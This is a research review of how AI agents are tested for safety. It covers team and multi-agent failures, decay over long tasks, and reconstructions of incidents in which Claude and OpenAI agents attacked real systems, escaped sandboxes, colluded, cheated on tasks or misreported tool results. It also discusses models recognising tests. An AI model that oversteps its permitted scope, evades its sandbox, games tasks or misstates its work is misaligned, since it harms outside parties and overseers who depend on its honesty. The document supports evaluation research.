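*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The paper measured safety as the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

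With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program scored 59 points lower on safety than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, the smallest of the five models. A company therefore couldn't use the gap on one task to predict the gap on another.

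Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and fix it. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, the estimated gap across all models fell from 24 points to 4. But they did not assign the behaviours at random, so something else could have caused both the lack of testing and the poor results. In the news task, the behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model.

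Group chats and code reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make a coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. A refund desk that splits cases between agents could similarly make one of them responsible for checking that nobody has already paid the refund.

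### Agents that serve different people

Agents in a team normally share a goal, but agents working for different users may compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with a separate agent for each user, in 77 scenarios. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not.

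A larger share of agents stayed idle in larger groups. In groups of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something at some point, but in groups of 16, only 10% and 25% did. The average number of active agents per group fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger groups also had different scenarios, so group size may not be the only cause.

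In another environment, agents arranged shared meals and trips. One user's special request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had received the message before ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the order met the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no change. Tests of a remedy therefore need unchanged reruns for comparison, because some failed cases succeed when simply run again.

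| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Contents and labels of the record, warnings, network links, sometimes team size | Type of task, the rule against cheating, one faulty test |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One agent or a team, division of responsibility, model | Nine agents per team in the programming tasks, data, goals |
| Paliskara and colleagues | One agent for everybody or one each, ability to send messages, model | Requests and shared resource within each scenario |

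### Longer tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰), if errors are independent and it never corrects one. Because this accumulated error comes from a constant error rate, a tester could in principle predict the result from short tests, but the estimate of that rate has to be very precise. Three errors in 300 steps, for example, suggest 99% accuracy but are compatible with a success rate on 100-step tasks of anywhere from about 5% to 81%.

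Long tasks can also change how the agent behaves, which short tests can't show. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two effects with a simple task. A model received a dictionary that gave each word a number. In every turn it looked up one word and added its number to a running total, so no turn was harder to plan than any other. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% per turn, a model would still complete 69 turns without error about half the time, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below half within 15 turns.

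The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Very large models without step-by-step reasoning were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but did worse the more errors it contained. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This suggests that a refund agent could be tested easily by giving it a half-finished backlog, with or without mistakes in its notes, and comparing its next decisions.

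In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that success fell by a constant proportion per step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, as expected if errors accumulate. One of the sharp exceptions was a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with 2 or 4 steps, 87% of the time with 8, and 13% with 16. If the error rate had been constant, the result at 8 steps would imply about 75% at 16. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. Some of that decline may be earlier errors carried forward, since agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

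These were small or old models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests newer ones on writing code for working 3D scenes. GPT-6 Astra's score on tasks with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short tasks, but the benchmark does not keep the difficulty of each stage constant.

Counting the steps an agent took can also mislead, because failed attempts make a run longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) avoids this problem by defining length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) varies task length separately from the number of misleading options, and 13 models did worse as either increased.

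### Full contexts and long tool lists

Longer tasks also give the model more text to read, but several experiments suggest that this is not the main cause of the decline. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), adding irrelevant text to each item did little harm. *ProgramDistill* (2026) found that success kept falling as tasks required more dependent repairs, even after the amount of text had levelled off. Agents got worse faster when Mittal shortened the history they could see.

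A long context can affect which rules an agent follows. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules early in a conversation about a software fault, then asked for a report at different points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost perfectly throughout.

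Some conversations also included 20 extra tool definitions. For two models, Gamage compared these with neutral definitions of similar length, and attributed 62–100% of the extra violations to the definitions' content rather than their length. Nobody has yet tested whether a more consequential rule, such as "never refund after 30 days", fades at the same rate as a rule about bullet points. Still, a monitor that checks only for things the agent must include could miss violations of such a rule. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that agent software can also delete rules when it summarises old messages to save space, and that this affected company policies much more than general safety norms.

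Adding tools can make an agent gradually less accurate or cause it to fail suddenly. In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini found the right tool 98% of the time when it had 10 to choose from and 88% of the time when it had 100. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B completed nine of ten tasks with 42 tools and again with 200, but could not run with 2,000. The definitions of 200 tools took up about 47,000 tokens per turn, so scaling up that figure would have predicted the failure better than the two successful tests did.

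### From small groups to large ones

Vaid compared team sizes directly and found almost no effect on cheating. With an empty record, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of 256. But a larger team is more likely to contain an agent that cheats first. If each agent independently cheated 4% of the time without seeing another cheat, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 25% in a team of 7 and over 99.9% in a team of 256.

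| Team size | Chance of at least one such cheat |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15% |
| 16 | 48% |
| 64 | 93% |
| 256 | Over 99.9% |

If every agent can read the record and the system accepts the cheat, most of the team may then copy it. The risk rises smoothly with team size, but a company that tested teams of 4 and deployed teams of 64 would see a sudden jump. A tester could estimate both the rate of first cheats and the rate of copying by running one live agent at a time. The calculation fails if cheating depends mostly on the problem, as Vaid's two network problems suggest it might.

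A true threshold can arise when agents see only a few others. In Vaid's networks, a new cheater has five neighbours besides the one it copied. As a rough rule, the cheat will spread if, on average, more than one of those five copies it, and die out if fewer do, almost regardless of the total number of agents.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured a threshold in groups choosing between two opinions. An agent chose the first opinion with probability

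½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

where *m* is that opinion's lead in the group (from −1 to 1), *β* is the agent's tendency to follow the majority, and *h* is its own bias. When *β* is large and *h* is small, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would normally reject. At *β* = 2, this can happen for any bias weaker than about 0.27. Adding agents that never change their minds makes the group switch abruptly at a critical number, and it may not switch back when they leave. That number need not be small: in one example, 35 stubborn agents tipped a group of 50.

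*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on group size. Pairs of agents repeatedly chose one of two words and earned points for matching. Larger groups settled on the same word in a greater share of runs, and above a certain size, every run that reached agreement settled on that word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case, groups of six or more settled on the word that individual agents liked less, so a test with five agents would have given the wrong idea of what larger groups do.

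Flint and colleagues simulated the large groups instead of running thousands of models. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory of its last five encounters, only 1,365 in all. A refund agent's conversations vary far too much to list this way, but a similar method might work for a single decision, such as whether to copy a colleague's shortcut.

Checking such a prediction requires many groups at several sizes. Agents in a group influence each other, so Vaid's 12 networks are closer to 12 observations than to 9,167. If a failure affects 5% of groups, a tester needs 59 groups for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Running 59 groups of each size in the table would take 20,060 agents, about as many as in all of Vaid's experiments, and could still miss a threshold above 256 agents. Real incidents are hard to use as a substitute. The Cooperative AI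 Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident may already have been looking for ways to cheat when they found each other's messages.

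## Failures on live systems and attempts to reproduce them

To rerun a real failure, a researcher needs a full record of what the agent saw and did. Anthropic had such records for four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during security tests, so its researchers could return a model to the moment before a harmful action, change one thing it had seen, and let it continue. They also rebuilt the situations in simulation and ran other models in them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports both kinds of experiment.

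### Tests that reached real systems

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. They also set no limits on where the model could look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model each acted against real systems. Anthropic is most worried by the Mythos 5 case, in which the model published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

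These incidents happened in tests that went wrong, not in ordinary deployment. The models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents still matter because they did real harm and Anthropic had no warning of it from its earlier tests. Those tests never included a cybersecurity exercise with both mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution. A covering array for pairs of conditions would have included that combination, but only if somebody had already listed both conditions as parameters.

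Two of the tasks became impossible partway through. The research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, which a shorter test would not have reached. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake had disabled the command for that, and it tried seven more times before the session ended. A tester who sets conditions only at the start of a run would miss the unreachable target, because the agent caused that problem during the run.

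Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500, had attacked outside organisations. (Anthropic found the fourth incident, a single run, later.) Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. This suggests that the situation mattered more than chance variation in the model's output. If so, a tester who recreates the situation should see the failure often, even though it was rare across all the runs.

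### Changing one piece of evidence

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model failed to find the data in its intended target, came across the real company with the similar name, and attacked it. The researchers edited the transcript just before key decisions and reran the model. The table shows how often it still attacked the real company.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Took more intrusive action | Total |
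|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are multiples of 1/48, so there were probably 48 reruns per condition. Zero failures in 48 reruns would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

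The extra sign of realism made no difference because Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real. When the researchers interrupted it to ask, it identified the company as real 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also answered, wrongly, that it had permission to access the system, and it rated an arrangement between the company and the organisers of the exercise as the most likely explanation.

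Varying permission would have moved the failure rate from 69% to zero, while varying how real the target looked would have produced rates of 69% and 67%. A tester who varied only the target's realism might have concluded that the environment hardly mattered. The useful parameters are the ones the agent's decision depends on, which may not be the ones that seem most important to the tester. Asking the agent what it thinks is going on can help identify them, although Anthropic found that the answers changed with the wording of the question.

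Suppose a refund agent confuses two customers with the same name. Adding detail to the second customer's record would probably not stop it from paying the wrong one, but a note that the record belongs to a different case might. A test that varied only the amount of detail would miss the effect of the note.

The parameter that matters can also differ between models. Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The researchers reran the episode with stronger evidence that the internet was real, introduced just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued acting outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger evidence.

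One further edit did stop Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. The edit added an outright statement to a tool's output that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet. In 22% of reruns, though, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A test that varied the evidence of realism only from weak to strong but arguable would have found no effect on behaviour, so testers need to choose a parameter's range as carefully as the parameter itself.

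### One run is a poor guide

The research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. In its first report, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models discussed had done this, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The caution was justified. When researchers reran the research model from the same point, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. When they inserted a statement that the situation was real into the model's reasoning, it backed off every time.

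The first report also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed. It had taken their stated beliefs at face value, and the reruns showed that changing what Mythos 5 said about its situation did not necessarily change what it did.

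Another edit to the instructions gave the research model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used it in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was down. In reruns that started from a later point, when the model was trying to work out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to give up is a part of the environment that test designers may overlook, and here it prevented the failure completely when it came early enough.

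Timing mattered just as much for a reminder of which systems the task covered. The table shows how often Mythos 5 stopped, by the amount of its own work between the reminder and the decision.

| Turns between reminder and decision | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern. In Gamage's experiments, some models gradually stopped following a formatting rule over about a dozen turns, whereas this reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns. A test that states a rule right before the agent has to apply it will therefore make some agents look much safer than they are in long tasks.

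Short tests can also mislead. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described incoming evidence that way after only about 1% of its actions. A quick test of whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system would therefore have been reassuring. The failure depended on what the model had already done, so a test would need either a very long run or a prepared history.

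All of these experiments began with a failure that Anthropic already knew about, so they are useful for explaining it but could not have helped a tester discover it. The histories also contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have encouraged it to continue. In reruns that lasted several turns, another model invented the tool results. Language models did most of the grading, so Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates.

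### Rebuilding the situations from scratch

To see what models would do without such a history, Anthropic rebuilt the situations with an internal version of Petri, its automated auditor. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution was outside the permitted systems, on a simulated internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model took any of several actions, such as faking an identity, planting a harmful package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. The second scenario used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox (an isolated workspace).

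| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. A failure that appeared in six of 141,006 reviewed runs was therefore easy to produce once testers built a suitable scenario. The difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models is far too large to be due to chance, while the newer models differ from each other by about three runs.

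Anthropic states that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every reconstruction, but Sonnet 4.6 attempted to escape more often (70% against 59%). The models' rankings in the two scenarios also have a Spearman correlation of exactly zero. Mythos 5.1 never attempted an escape but did severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so a developer who had built only the escape scenario would have missed this harm.

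The percentages don't predict how often agents will fail in real use. The auditor actively tries to bring out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. To estimate a failure rate for real use, a tester would also need to know how often an impossible task and unclear permission occur together there, which nobody knows.

A separate case gives some idea of how much the auditor may inflate the rate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is about a quarter of the rate in the reconstruction. Anthropic's caution would predict a lower rate, but the two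 figures count different actions in different tasks, so the difference between them does not measure the sim-to-real gap. The 21% is not a deployment rate either, because AISI describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive.

### When the model thinks the scene is fake

In every harmful run of the capture-the-flag reconstruction, the model's reasoning treated some part of the scene as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people or companies it dealt with were bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after stating that they were in a simulation.

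The models were right that the people were simulated, which makes the result hard to interpret. A language model writes those people's messages, which may sound machine-written. If a model correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do to a real company. But Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion during the incident, when it was wrong, and acted on it for hours. The belief is part of the failure, so discarding every run where a model expresses it would discard the behaviour that the test is meant to detect.

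Recognising a test can make a model behave better as well as worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, as peralice points out, but it means that testers cannot correct for recognition by always adjusting the failure rate in the same direction.

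### What the earlier tests failed to distinguish

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 shows how insensitive the earlier tests were. The company trained one version with a few tasks that developers had deliberately made impossible, and rewarded it on those tasks only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained a second version without them, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse in the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the variation that Anthropic normally saw between training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it.

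After the incidents, the researchers wrote 12 scenarios to measure biased reasoning, such as explaining away a prohibition or evidence that a target is real. They resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider set of these alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the resulting model averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. The retrained model had more of the tasks than the first version did, so the comparison does not prove that the new scenarios would have separated the original two versions. It does support the idea from robotics that more varied training helps, here with behaviour rather than skill.

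Anthropic now includes the reconstructed scenarios in its standard pre-release testing. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the system card for Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has separate sections on impossible tasks, harmful packages and sandbox escapes. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model showed less tendency to escape in controlled tests. Anthropic also trains its models to stop when a task is impossible, so some of the improvement on these tests may come from familiarity with such tasks.

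### The OpenAI incident and its simplified copy

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of this incident. A single model received a task it could not complete honestly and could find notes from other agents about how to carry out the attack. Anthropic made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness instead of skill. None of the eight production Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs.

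Because the variant attacked in some runs, the production models' zeros can't be explained by a scenario that gave no model a workable opportunity or reason to attack. But the zeros do not rule out a low rate. The variant's margin of error, 26% to 52%, is consistent with about 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, its true rate could be as high as 6%.

Training is one possible explanation for the difference. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) made the variant by training a model in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. The checkpoint they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in their simulations of recent incidents, so the additional training almost certainly caused the change. It is less clear whether something similar happened to OpenAI's agents, and Qi and colleagues call cheating in training only a plausible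 risk factor. Their model also appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader to satisfy, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem.

The zeros may also be due to differences between companies' models. METR reports that the agents in the real incident ran on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. Claude models might have refused in the same circumstances. Running the OpenAI models in Anthropic's simulation would help distinguish this explanation from the others. If they also scored zero, the simulation would probably be missing something that mattered.

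The attempts to reproduce these failures most obviously lack scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. At least one agent is much more likely to start something harmful in a group of 1,200 than in a few dozen separate runs, as with the first cheat in Vaid's teams. The outcome then depends on how readily the others join in.

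The notes in the simulation cover part of this second stage, since many of the real agents found a message board that was already in use. But notes cannot answer questions, hand out assignments or show that hundreds of others have already joined. They may also be less persuasive than real messages, just as experimenter-written cheats were less persuasive than real ones in Vaid's study. Researchers could reconstruct the incident more closely by replaying the real message board to one live agent at a time, at different stages of the incident, and measuring how often the agent joins. That would cost far less than running 1,200 agents, but it would not capture any effect the new agent has on the others.

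## Forecasts checked against production, and whether models recognise a test

Replaying real records can also help before a model is released. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and uses the results to forecast how often the model will misbehave. After release, it compares the forecasts with how often the model did misbehave. None of the perturbation experiments included this comparison.

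### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the method in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
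4. Fix the instructions for the graders (language models that label each reply) and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a customer told the current refund agent that a lamp had arrived broken, the agent asked for a photo, and the customer sent one. The new agent would see this exchange and decide what to do next, even if it would never have asked for a photo itself. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

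The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

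Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the researchers had seen the outcomes. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's usual test for harmful content uses challenging prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, there were 13 cases where the rate of one kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

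Three of the prompts' six misses involved extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of the remaining ten and the prompts in seven. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

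| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because it was only 4% too low even though the rate tripled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5x across all forecasts.

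The 60 forecasts for three releases had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for rare and common behaviours. This figure makes the method look better than it is. The rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about two to over 300 per 100,000, so any forecast that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation works out at 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue gives 0.87.

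### What the forecasts got wrong

The main registered test compared the simulation with that same assumption of unchanged rates. If a behaviour occurs in *K* of *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation had a better (lower) score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, so there was no sign of an improvement). The gain from the accurate forecast about tools roughly cancelled the loss from the forecast about made-up facts, and calculator hacking made the total worse.

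The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those cases. For the other nine behaviours, the simulation came closer only three times. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

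The simulation's estimates were more accurate than those based on the challenging prompts for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). This evidence is weakened because the researchers corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, although both corrections counted against their own method. The forecasts they registered before release were not significantly more accurate than either the prompts (p = 0.13) or the assumption of unchanged rates (p = 0.64). OpenAI's later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra still reports results on challenging requests from production.

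The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The problem had tripled, but a developer who relied on the forecast would have thought it was nearly solved.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the search in step 3 works. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search found it when the researchers later simulated that release. This is only one example, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers take this to rule out any new misbehaviour that occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming the search never misses anything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

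The forecasts and the outcomes also come from the same graders. If a grader never detects a kind of deception, it will report a rate of zero before and after release, and the forecast will look perfect.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay differs from the real system. The researchers separated these two causes with a third set of replies, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own past conversations instead of GPT-5.2's.

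- *Replay environment.* They compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users in the replay with its real replies. The model and the requests are the same, so any difference beyond chance must come from the replay.
- *User requests.* They compared GPT-5.4's replays of its own conversations with its replays of GPT-5.2's. The replay system is the same, so any difference must come from the conversations.

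The largest errors came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect copy of the real system, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay environment generated replies with different software from production, and they have since fixed this.

The software around a model can therefore greatly change how often it misbehaves, even with the same model and requests. A company can check for this before it has a new model. If the current refund agent pays a refund twice in 20 of 100,000 real conversations but in only 2 of 100,000 replayed ones, the replay is missing something, and a forecast of double payments by the new agent would probably be too low.

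Changes in user requests reduced the forecasts' accuracy less, but the comparison covered successive versions of one product, and a new feature could change what people ask for much more. For the median behaviour, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions during those weeks, so users may not have caused all of this variation. The researchers now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

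### Simulating the tools

An agent that uses tools is harder to replay. If the new agent calls a tool the old one did not, there is no recorded result to give it. Letting it use the real tool could cause the harm the test is supposed to forecast.

The researchers worked on this problem with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex. A language model played the tools. To measure realism, they showed a judge model the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the judge could not tell, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. At first it did so in 11.6% of comparisons. The researchers then gave the model that played the tools more to work with:

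- the original session, so that it could repeat a recorded result or imitate a recorded failure
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time.

GPT-5.4 acted as both the judge and the tools, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes, and a stronger judge might do better. Endings that look real could still contain the wrong number of failures. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools. According to OpenAI, its misbehaviour rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but this forecast was reported without later outcomes to check it against.

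A refund agent would be harder to simulate in one respect, because read-only access shows what an order contains but not what happens when the agent sends a payment. If no recorded session includes a service that pays and then times out, the simulated service is unlikely to behave that way.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's logs, so OpenAI repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less.

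Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though the conversations were older than the behaviour. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they include few of the situations in which agents get into trouble.

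Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of these conversations. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, the automated auditor, GPT-5.4's ranking and Petri's had a Spearman correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri puts models in extreme situations, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which of two explanations is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's average scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as agreeing too readily, in which case neither ranking reveals much about rare disasters.

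### How easily models recognise a test

Another possible advantage of replay is that the conversations look real, because they mostly are. In the deployment simulation study, GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own runs and classified each as a test or real use. Monitors also searched its reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for thoughts about how it was being overseen or graded.

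| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Thinks about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
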